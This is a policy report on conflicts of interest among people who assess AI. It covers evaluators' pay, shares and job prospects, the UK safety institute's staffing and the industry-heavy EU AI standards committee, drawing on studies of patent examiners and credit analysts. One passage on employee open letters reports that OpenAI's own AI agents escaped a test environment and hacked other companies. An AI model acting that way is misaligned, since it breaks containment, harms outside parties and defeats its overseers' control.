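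Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimates come from a comparison that adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success rate. Within each specialist unit, applications reach examiners more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick the strong ones from a favoured firm. The patents granted to future employers also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

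It could still be that firms hired examiners who happened to have been generous to them, in which case the hope of a job explained nothing. Tabakovic and Wollmann made three checks:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. The strictest comparison puts this difference at 5.0 percentage points.
- The favouritism towards future employers was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
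- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

The result for firms near examiners' universities is the most persuasive, because examiners had chosen where to study before they decided any applications. Attachment to a familiar place could explain some generosity to those firms, but then examiners who stayed at the patent office should have shown it too. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal, since an examiner might just avoid annoying firms she could imagine working for.

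A patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while law firms paid new patent attorneys up to $160,000. The law firm jobs these examiners hoped for would at most have about doubled their pay.

### Credit analysts

Investment banks often hire analysts from the agencies that rate their products. Kempf studied 245 analysts at one of these agencies, Moody's, and 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities backed by pools of loans or other assets. She measured a rating's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected it. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own records.

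An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to move to a prestigious bank, a 78% increase over the average analyst's chance. For the evaluator in the invented example, a 5.5-point increase in the chance of being hired would be worth £66,000.

To test whether the prospect of a bank job itself improved analysts' ratings, Kempf looked at two changes outside an analyst's control that made a move to a bank more likely. Sometimes banks' demand for staff jumped, and sometimes colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products left for banks. On both measures, a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of moving to a bank improved accuracy by about 38% to 44%. Analysts might also have learned about a bank's products from friends who worked there, which could have contributed to the second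 result but wouldn't explain the first.

Generous ratings improved an analyst's chances with the bank whose deal she had rated generously, but not her prospects overall. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) similarly found in *Revolving doors on Wall Street* that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated other firms' ratings.

Kempf concludes that career prospects probably did more to improve ratings than to distort them. But she compared analysts with their colleagues in years when agencies gave far too many of these securities high ratings, so the most accurate analysts may only have been less wrong than the rest.

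### Why the results differ

According to Kempf, the studies disagree because they compare different things. Researchers who look at all moves into the private sector tend to find that the people who leave were tougher or more accurate, while those who look at how assessors treated the firms that later hired them tend to find favours. Both can be true of the same person, who may be careful in general but slightly less so with one firm.

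| Assessors | Where they went | Had they assessed that employer's work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Private sector in general | The study could not tell | More departures when enforcement was tough |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Law firms | The study did not require it | Tougher outcomes, with some exceptions |
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Law firms that file patents | Yes | More patents granted |
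| Credit analysts (Kempf) | Investment banks | In some cases | Accuracy helped with banks generally, and generosity with the bank concerned |

Employers also differ in what they gain from the assessor's decision. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when enforcement is tough, so an SEC lawyer's toughness doesn't hurt the firm, and it shows that she is good at her job. A firm that files patents benefits when the examiner grants them. An examiner's skill is also harder to see than a rating analyst's, because a bad patent may take years to attract attention, whereas Moody's corrected its analysts' ratings.

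The few companies that build the most capable models are both the ones an AI evaluator tests and the ones most able to raise her salary. In this important respect, she is closer to a patent examiner than to a credit analyst. Credit analysts were almost four times as likely to move to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were, but an evaluator whose unit tests every leading company has no untested one to join.

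But AI companies also benefit when someone finds a flaw before criminals do. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that attacks models to find weaknesses, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. A company might therefore want to hire an evaluator who broke its safeguards, as long as she told the company first. It would have less reason to welcome a published report that called those safeguards inadequate. If evaluators respond to that difference, they will test thoroughly but word their public findings mildly, and counting only the flaws they found would not reveal this leniency.

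### Pay, shares and who takes the job

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The £400,000 pay gap in the invented example implies a company salary of £545,000 a year, which seems cautious compared with such offers. If the gap were £1 million, each percentage point added to the chance of a job would be worth £30,000.

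A government unit offers more than salary. AISI's *Careers* page lists a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, access to models before their release and the freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". The pension contribution is smaller than the headline pay suggests, because technical staff receive part of their pay as an allowance on top of base salary. On a base of £70,000, it would be about £20,300. Most people who could get a company job must be attracted by something other than pay and pension.

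The pay gap can therefore weaken independence by raising the reward for pleasing a company, but it also discourages people who care mainly about money from joining the unit. Someone who gives up £400,000 a year to test models probably thinks the work matters, and may have been worried about AI long before she joined. If AISI's evaluators turned out to be stricter than company staff, this self-selection alone could explain the difference.

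Some people who accept lower pay give up the higher salary only temporarily. Some AISI staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests a stint rather than a career. The experience could make them more valuable to a company. An employer may find it hard to distinguish someone who accepts a pay cut because she doesn't want to work for a company from someone who expects to earn the money back.

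Higher pay elsewhere may also lead staff to leave. Lucca and colleagues found that the median bank regulator stayed six years, and that those with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who began in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with an estimated 64% of those who began two decades later. If the people most attracted by company pay left an evaluation unit first, the remaining staff would seem increasingly independent.

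Shares create a more direct conflict of interest than a possible future job. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages over several years if they stay. Suppose a company promises an engineer £2 million of shares in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she loses £1.5 million. If the company instead lends her to an evaluation unit and her shares keep vesting, she still has a stake in the company whose model she tests. If the shares she holds or expects to receive are still worth £2 million in total, a damning report that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost her £20,000.

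An expert who resigns from her company no longer has unvested shares as a reason to stay, but if she keeps her vested shares, she still profits when the company does well. She can end that interest by selling them, as one of AISI's founders did with his stake in an AI company, but she may still hope to go back to the company.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's account of his move from a funder to an AI company shows in unusual detail how one person weighed these considerations. He had worked full-time since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on risks from AI, among other causes. In late 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he thought this might be the most useful work he could do to make AI safer, though he remained seriously worried about the technology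 and supported restraint in developing it.

In the version of his post on the forum LessWrong, Carlsmith also acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" and said he planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value.

A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept equity at all, arguing that someone who assessed Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if the assessment showed that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would go far towards removing it. But he said the money could support charities, his family and his future projects, and that a cash salary might also make him reluctant to cause trouble. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep the question under review. He noted that he would have a conflict even before any shares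 vested, because he could expect to receive them if he stayed.

Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, replied that equity hardly affected their decisions. They could not recall thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They believed that people's views were influenced far more by friends, colleagues and even where they choose to live. A reader answered that people are not aware of everything that sways them. The forensic experts' poor judgment of who was vulnerable to bias supports that answer. The employee may still be right that social influences are stronger. If so, banning equity would remove a conflict that outsiders can easily see but leave a larger one.

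Commenters also disagreed about whom an employee with shares in her company could persuade. Outsiders may trust her less because they cannot tell which of her statements serve the company, while colleagues may trust her more because she too would lose money if the company took her advice and slowed down.

Carlsmith's account is good evidence about selection because he set out his views and reasons before he started the job. Readers can also compare this detailed statement with what he says later. Researchers had no such statement for the officials lent to the European Commission. He showed the text to both organisations' communications staff before publication, though he said he was speaking only for himself. The post is a considered public statement by an unusually reflective person, and most people who change jobs leave no such record.

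### Letters and resignations

Working for an AI company does not seem to steadily turn people into its defenders, since many employees have asked governments to help restrain the industry. They did so in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building advanced models. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

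The letter was more modest than some headlines suggested. Its signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). According to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an international effort would produce these tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

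Employees who signed the letter were not necessarily defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself supported work on such tools. A company may also prefer slowing down along with its rivals to running an expensive race, even if it would never slow down alone. The letter shows that people can work at an AI company and express concern about AI publicly, but it does not show that they were willing to oppose their employer.

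Some employees may also have signed because of news from a week earlier, regardless of how their years at the company had affected their views. OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the episode shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who then spoke publicly about pacing development.

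An earlier letter in 2026 is better evidence of independence, although fewer people signed it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff at the two companies called for limits on military uses of AI. Their employers were reportedly negotiating a government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the staff were asking for something that could have lost their companies business.

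Neither letter can rule out drift, because people chose whether to sign. A company might hire 400 researchers who are worried about AI. If working there persuades half of them to stop worrying, and 150 of the remaining 200 sign a letter, the public sees 150 worried employees and may conclude that the company hasn't changed anyone, when it has changed 200 people. If only ten had signed, the public might conclude that the company had changed almost everyone, when the others might still be worried but afraid of losing their jobs.

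Resigning before shares vest is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature. It would be hard to accuse the engineer who gave up £1.5 million of saying what her employer wanted to hear. But people who leave are also self-selected. They may have held the strongest views from the start, or had enough savings to leave. The news would not cover someone who left for the same reasons but said nothing, or a colleague who became less worried and stayed.

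Critics have career prospects too. A researcher who hopes to work for a campaign group or a safety non-profit may improve her chances by speaking out, just as another might improve hers at a company by keeping quiet. The non-profit will probably pay less, so under the formula, she has little financial reason to exaggerate, but the formula doesn't include the respect she might gain from the people she hopes to join.

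## Whom do members of AI standards committees speak for?

Most people who write AI standards do so as part of their ordinary jobs rather than on secondment. Their employers pay for their time, so any influence those employers have on what they say is present from the first meeting.

This matters most in the European Union, where standards can settle what a law requires in practice. The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, employment and the courts. The European Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), to turn these requirements into detailed standards. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with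 the requirements it covers.

### How an expert gets a seat

CEN and CENELEC's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. An engineer who wants to work on an AI standard usually starts in her national body, which her company pays to join. She sits on its "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position on European drafts. The national body may then appoint her to a European working group, where experts draft the standard, or include her in its delegation to the full committee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work in much the same way worldwide.

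A company with offices in several countries can go through this process several times. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who had seen what seemed to be a consensus among people from seven countries who all had the same line manager.

Standards bodies differ in the capacity in which they expect people to act.

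| Setting | Who takes part | In what capacity | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC working group | Experts whom national bodies or partner organisations appoint | Personal | By consensus, with national votes later |
| CEN and CENELEC technical committee | National delegations | For the country | By consensus or national votes |
| IEEE, individual method | Individual engineers and other specialists | Personal, with affiliations disclosed | One vote per person |
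| IEEE, entity method | Companies and other organisations | For the organisation | One vote per organisation |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone who wants to | Personal | Chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" |

The ISO/IEC Directives, now in their 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), have long required working-group experts to act in a personal capacity and not as official representatives of the national body that appointed them. Committee chairs must set aside any national position and act in a purely international capacity. These rules protect the work from national governments and national standards bodies, but they don't require an expert to set aside her employer's position. An engineer can therefore comply fully and still argue for whatever suits her company.

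IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, requires participants under its individual method to disclose their affiliations, including anyone who pays for or sponsors their participation. A consultant must therefore name the client who sent her. Under IEEE's entity method, the company itself is the participant. By contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory says consultants in CEN and CENELEC need not publicly declare whose interests they represent.

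When an expert commits misconduct, the national body that appointed them can, under ISO guidance, require training, replace them or withdraw its support. The expert's employer can sanction them more simply by assigning them other work on the day of the next meeting.

### One clause from proposal to vote

Suppose a committee is writing a standard on how AI providers should manage quality, and someone proposes this clause: "Staff who did not develop the system shall test it before release." In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An engineer on the committee works for a large company whose developers test their own systems. If the clause keeps "shall", her company will have to reorganise its testing or find another way to show that it complies with the law.

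Members can start to influence the clause before anyone has written it. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and companies that already have an internal policy can submit it. The engineer might offer her company's testing policy simply because she knows it and thinks it works. Dutch officials lent to the European Commission similarly fell back on routines from home when they faced a new problem. If the committee uses her text as its starting point, colleagues who want separate testers will have to argue for a change.

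The working group then collects comments on a fuller draft. The quality management standard received over 1,100 comments at this stage and the risk management standard over 1,300, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which chairs the committee's task group on inclusiveness. With so many comments to resolve, the editor has a lot of influence, and can propose that the group reject a comment, merge it with another or leave it for a later edition. The convenor, who chairs the working group, decides when the members have discussed a point enough and whether they agree.

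Many people on a committee's list are absent when its standards are written. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. An engineer whose company gives her two days a week for committee work can attend every meeting about a clause, while an academic who wants the clause to say "shall" may have a lecture at the same time.

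After the working group finishes, the draft goes to a public enquiry. National bodies vote and comment, and anyone in a member country can comment through them. The engineer's colleagues in four other countries can each ask their mirror committee to support "should". Heads of delegation have to present their national committee's agreed position, but they have some freedom in how they do so, and one expert explained that "you can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

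| Point of entry | What could happen to the clause | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The company's own policy becomes the first version | Early contributions |
| Editing | The editor proposes rejecting comments that favour "shall" | The list of comments and responses |
| Chairing | The convenor declares agreement while some members still object | Minutes |
| Attendance | Supporters of "shall" miss the decisive meeting | Attendance records |
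| Ballot comments | Several countries send in the same company's wording | Comments from national bodies |

Outsiders can examine very little of the evidence about whom committee members speak for, because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies. Even with the documents, it would be hard to tell an employer's influence from an honest technical opinion. For example, an engineer at an AI company may think that developers make better testers because they know where a system is likely to fail.

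A European standard normally goes to a second, formal vote after the enquiry. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly delayed, CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to publish them without this vote if the enquiry was positive. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A "should" still in the draft at the enquiry would stay in the first edition, however many people objected to it, as long as the countries approved the draft as a whole. This gives more importance to early drafting, where people with the most paid time have the greatest advantage.

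The same package asked the committee to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. ETUC reported that some members raised concerns about the decisions and that the chair drew up a plan to take those concerns into account. Choosing active experts is a sensible way to finish a document quickly, but it limits the choice to people whose employers or funders had already paid for their participation.

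The European Commission is an outside check. Its officials attend meetings as observers and assess each finished standard, and they can refuse to cite one that falls short of the law. The Commission says that about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. Officials later found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for citation, and its drafters began rewriting it. An official who thought the Act required independent testing could object to the word "should". But the Act leaves many such details open, and the Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

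### Chairs, engineers who change firms and accounting rule-makers

Researchers have studied three of these channels in other fields: who holds the chair, what happens when engineers change firms, and how standard-setters' past careers relate to their proposals.

Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia have examined the affiliations of people who lead working groups in organisations that set standards for information and communications technology. Affiliations show which companies and countries hold these posts, but a company whose engineers do more of the technical work will naturally supply more chairs. To find out whether a chair helps her employer, researchers would need to compare the success of its proposals with that of similar proposals from equally active companies that did not hold the chair.

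In *Social Capital for Hire?* (2010), Gina Dokko and Lori Rosenkopf studied job moves among technical professionals on wireless standards committees. They found that firms could gain influence in a committee by hiring people who were already well connected there. Some of a company's apparent influence therefore depends on the relationships of the person it sends, and a rival can acquire that influence by hiring her. The study measured influence rather than loyalty, so it can't show whether engineers argued for different positions after changing employers.

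The closest evidence on what standard-setters propose comes from accounting. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013), Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna studied members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, and commissioners of the SEC, which oversees it. They compared these people's professional and political backgrounds with the relevance and reliability of the rules the board proposed. Relevance meant how useful the resulting accounts would be to investors, and reliability meant how far readers could depend on the figures.

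Board members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose rules that increased relevance and reduced reliability. This was partly because they tended to favour "fair value" methods, which record an asset at roughly what it would sell for today instead of its original cost. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party showed the opposite pattern, but only when the researchers left experience in financial services out of the analysis.

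Board members work full-time and have to cut ties with their former employers, so nobody was paying them to take a bank's side. Their earlier careers may have shaped their views, or people with those views may have gone into finance. The board may also have recruited financiers when fair value was already on its agenda. The study does not show that the proposals were bad for the public, since reasonable accountants disagree about fair value. It does suggest that an AI standards body could pay all its experts itself and still get proposals that reflect where they used to work.

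### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes the standards for the AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. Its code of conduct also limits what members can say about one another, though less than some reports suggest. Under the full wording given by the European Commission, participants need consent to reveal someone's identity or affiliation when using information that is not in the official minutes. One member nevertheless thought the confidentiality rules were too broad to let them discuss who was on the committee.

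Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, and IBM also had six former ones.

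The sample was incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If JTC 21 had 200 members, including all 143 whom the group found, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the committee, depending on who the other 57 were. With 300 members, the range would be 26% to 78%.

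Some kinds of members may be more likely than others to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a reason to advertise her role in writing its standards, while a civil servant has little to gain from doing so. But companies may discourage their staff from discussing confidential work in public, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

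In its first reply, the Commission largely accepted the finding. It acknowledged that industry still made up most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had clearly sent more experts than for other safety laws. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, agreed that large companies typically had more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilised everything they could.

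A year later the Commission gave a different account. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the Commission had to answer detailed questions. In February 2026 it cited a survey, begun in March 2025 by JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

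The two counts may not conflict if many consultants described themselves as independent. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had done so, companies would have accounted for only 38% of it. The same 143 people would then have a business majority only if consultants were counted as business. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who her clients are, which a questionnaire about represented interests can't establish unless she names them.

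Nobody outside the committee can check the survey, because CEN and CENELEC published the results only on their internal platform. ETUC promised a summary in its next newsletter, but the November 2025 issue did not contain one. How many people answered the survey also matters, because members who care about inclusiveness were probably more willing to answer it.

Membership counts are more reliable for the national committees, because some national bodies publish who takes part. Of the 52 listed members of the Dutch AI committee, 30 came from industry, as did more than half the members of the French and British committees. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These committees decide how countries vote, so their membership may matter more than that of JTC 21 itself. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations,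 including Ireland's.

The Commission does not want to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that such a rule would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of technical expertise. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but a weaker one against publishing their affiliations. IEEE participants have to disclose theirs and can still take part. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publication would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The European Ombudsman was still pursuing the issue in April 2026, when its letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

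### Did the companies get their way?

The group with the most people on a committee does not necessarily get the result it wants. JTC 21's longest-running dispute offers some evidence of this, because the large technology companies appear to have lost the main argument.

Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that big US companies wanted the committee to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The editor of that standard worked for Microsoft and also edited the corresponding item at JTC 21. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defined risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own lost opportunities.

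The committee eventually decided to write a European standard, keeping the international text only where it fitted. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. National bodies later approved ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard as well, by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions. But according to ETUC, it does not cover all the Act's requirements, so companies that want the presumption of compliance will need the new European standard.

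The new standard, EN 18286, came from a working group whose convenor represented small businesses, and the group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. The companies' numbers were therefore not enough to impose the text they reportedly preferred. They may still have gained from the dispute, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the sources suspected that the delay was deliberate, but Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent before they call something capture, and suspicion doesn't meet that standard. The unanimous agreement also doesn't rule out that someone weakened individual clauses during drafting.

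The committee still has much of its work to do. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert it becomes applicable on 14 October 2026 under a Commission decision. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development. The risk management standard, probably the most contested, is unfinished. German readers can comment on the draft until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight reached the enquiry stage in late May, about four months later than planned.

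### Money for everyone else

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers each a recognised organisation to represent them in standards work. These organisations can take part in technical discussions but cannot vote. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from an event for committee officers, ETUC, which represents workers, said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. It said that to influence the vote it would have to persuade the national bodies, and that it did not have 34 experts to send to them. It also has a formal "right of opinion", which it described as nice to have but with "limited teeth".

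The EU does fund these organisations, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. This money has to cover every kind of standard, not just those for AI. At an illustrative €90,000 a year per expert, ETUC's grant would pay for about four people to follow subjects from machinery and protective equipment to AI. ECOS has a larger grant but seems to monitor the AI work without taking an active part.

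Smaller sources of funding support individuals. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, funds European experts who work in standards organisations, according to its *Following the Fellows*. Its records list one fellow as convenor for EN 18286, so such funding can reach people in influential positions. According to ETUC, the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society work on AI, paid for ANEC to train nine consumer specialists from eight countries to join their national mirror committees.

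Some national bodies make such help needlessly hard to use. HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024) reports that eight of the 14 EU member states surveyed that year had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work. An academic who finds the money may still have to work out alone whom to ask. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents.

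These funders have their own aims. StandICT.eu wants a stronger European presence in international committees, and the Commission both pays the recognised organisations and judges the standards they help to write. An expert who depends on a grant may hesitate to annoy whoever renews it, much as an engineer may hesitate to annoy her manager. Public funding usefully widens the range of interests represented on committees, but it does not make the members it supports independent.

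### What a list of members cannot show

A list of members can reveal over-representation if it names the right employers, but it cannot reveal drift. Suppose a committee has 55 members from business and 45 from elsewhere, and 36 of the 45 want "shall" in the clause on independent testing. Two years later, the list still shows 55 and 45, but only 27 of the 45 want "shall". Nine people may have changed their minds after years of meetings with industry engineers, or nine may have left and their organisations sent replacements who preferred "should". A second list with names would show who had left, but not the members' views on the clause.

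JTC 21's task group planned to track changes over time by combining its survey with attendance records from the committee's main meetings, according to ETUC (2025). The survey asked about nationality, gender and the interests that members represented. If the group repeats it, the results could show whether more trade unionists or fewer consultants are attending, but would not show whether a trade unionist who had attended for five years had come to see the issues as an engineer does.

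No published study seems to have followed members of AI standards committees over time to see whether their views changed, but there are reasons to expect some change. Many corporate experts meet both at JTC 21 and at its international counterpart, and some have worked in standards for twenty years. A newcomer from a consumer group has to learn their procedures and vocabulary before anyone takes her drafts seriously. In the process she might come to accept that certain demands are "not how standards are written", which would be cultural capture. But her colleagues might equally come to share her concerns. People who attend for years may also become more attached to the committee than to whoever sent them.

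The IETF would be a good place to look for such changes, because its working groups discuss drafts on public mailing lists and participants often mention their employers. One group is working on how websites can state whether AI developers may use their content, a question on which publishers and AI companies have opposing interests. Researchers could compare what engineers argued before and after they changed employers, with colleagues who stayed in their jobs as a control group. If an engineer reversed her position soon after moving from a publisher to an AI company, the new employer would be the most likely explanation, though she might have moved because her views were already changing. A slow shift by someone who had not changed jobs would look more like drift.

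JTC 21's records are closed, so a study of drift among its members would need their cooperation. The committee could ask each new member to write down privately what she would want in a few disputed clauses, then ask her again every year, even after she leaves.

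## Do government AI evaluation units favour the companies they test?

Standards committee members stay on their employers' payrolls, but most people in government evaluation units have left their old employers. A company that wanted a more favourable report would have to rely on evaluators' old loyalties, their hopes of a future job, or the unit's need for access to its models. The need for access could influence even an evaluator who disliked the company. Most of the public evidence concerns the UK's AISI, which has published more about its people than its counterparts have.

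### Secondments and hires

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both were hires rather than secondees, but AISI also uses secondments. One of its 2024 job adverts offered a temporary contract, a loan or a secondment for 12 to 24 months.

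The confirmed secondees were the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways of governing new technology. The taskforce that became AISI took them on to develop tests of AI's social effects (*Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*). In 2024 AISI announced plans for secondments to and from its Canadian counterpart.

| Who | Came from | Arrangement | What followed |
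|---|---|---|---|
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project | Secondment | Return expected |
| David Krueger | University post | Six months helping to set up the unit | Returned to academia and advocacy |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Hire | Leaving to start a non-profit, but still advising AISI |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | Appointment as chair, alongside his investment work | Still chair in May 2026 |
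| Staff on a "tour of duty" | Often AI companies, or with offers from them | Mostly hires | Free to go anywhere |

No public record seems to show a leading AI company lending AISI an engineer whom it expected back, so the engineer imagined in the earlier sections is still hypothetical there. The more immediate risk is that someone who has resigned from a company will test its models, perhaps while hoping to go back.

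AISI had an incentive to recruit people who had learned about frontier AI inside the industry. In early 2024 it described its core performance indicator as the total years of frontier AI experience in its team, which had risen from 150 to 168 in two months. That measure counted a researcher's ten years at AI companies but not a toxicologist's ten years working on nerve agents. It was an understandable target for a new unit with few technical staff.

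Security vetting also limits who can join these units. A 2026 advert for chemical and biological specialists, *Expression of Interest*, made employment conditional on clearance. The highest level of clearance required applicants to have lived in the UK for at least five of the previous ten years. That would rule out most engineers a Californian company might offer to lend.

The American unit, CAISI, is much smaller, with a budget of about $10 million for 2026. The head of safety at its predecessor, who had worked at OpenAI, was also hired rather than seconded. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from companies.

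The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission. Its contract staff work for the Commission on fixed terms, so they count as hires. Its seconded national experts are secondees, mostly from public bodies. Outside contractors are neither hires nor secondees, because they stay with their own firms. Their possible conflicts of interest depend on which AI companies those firms also serve.

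### Ian Hogarth's shares

In June 2023, Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. He held shares in several companies whose models or services fell within the taskforce's work. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he agreed with the department's most senior official to sell investments directly related to the taskforce, to withdraw from buying decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses.

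Four of Hogarth's holdings fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold those in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from the one in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department considered it out of scope. The sale was prudent, since techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists Faculty among the organisations that worked with the taskforce.

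He sold the shares at their value when he became chair, not their value on the day of the sale. If a holding was worth £100 in June 2023 and £150 when he sold it, he received £100. Otherwise he would have profited from anything the taskforce did in the meantime that raised the value of the shares.

Selling his Anthropic shares cost Hogarth $10 million or more, according to Kornaraki (2026) in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported that it might soon reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the lower figure would be worth about $22.5 million at the higher one, before dilution from new shares.

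He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. The agreement required him to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within AISI's scope, though he could remain a small, passive investor in a fund that held them. None of the three main requirements concerned his next job, and selling his investments could not remove the goodwill that an early backer may feel towards a company's founders. Giving up a sum like that is still good evidence that money would not sway him, but it tells us nothing about the staff who write the reports, because they were not asked to do the same.

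### Geoffrey Irving's two accounts

Irving described his reasons for working at AISI near the beginning of his time there and again as he prepared to leave. In *Why I joined AISI*, written after he started in April 2024, he said he had moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself and too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He thought most people at AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He had also felt uneasy working on safety at a company when the same work sped up AI development.

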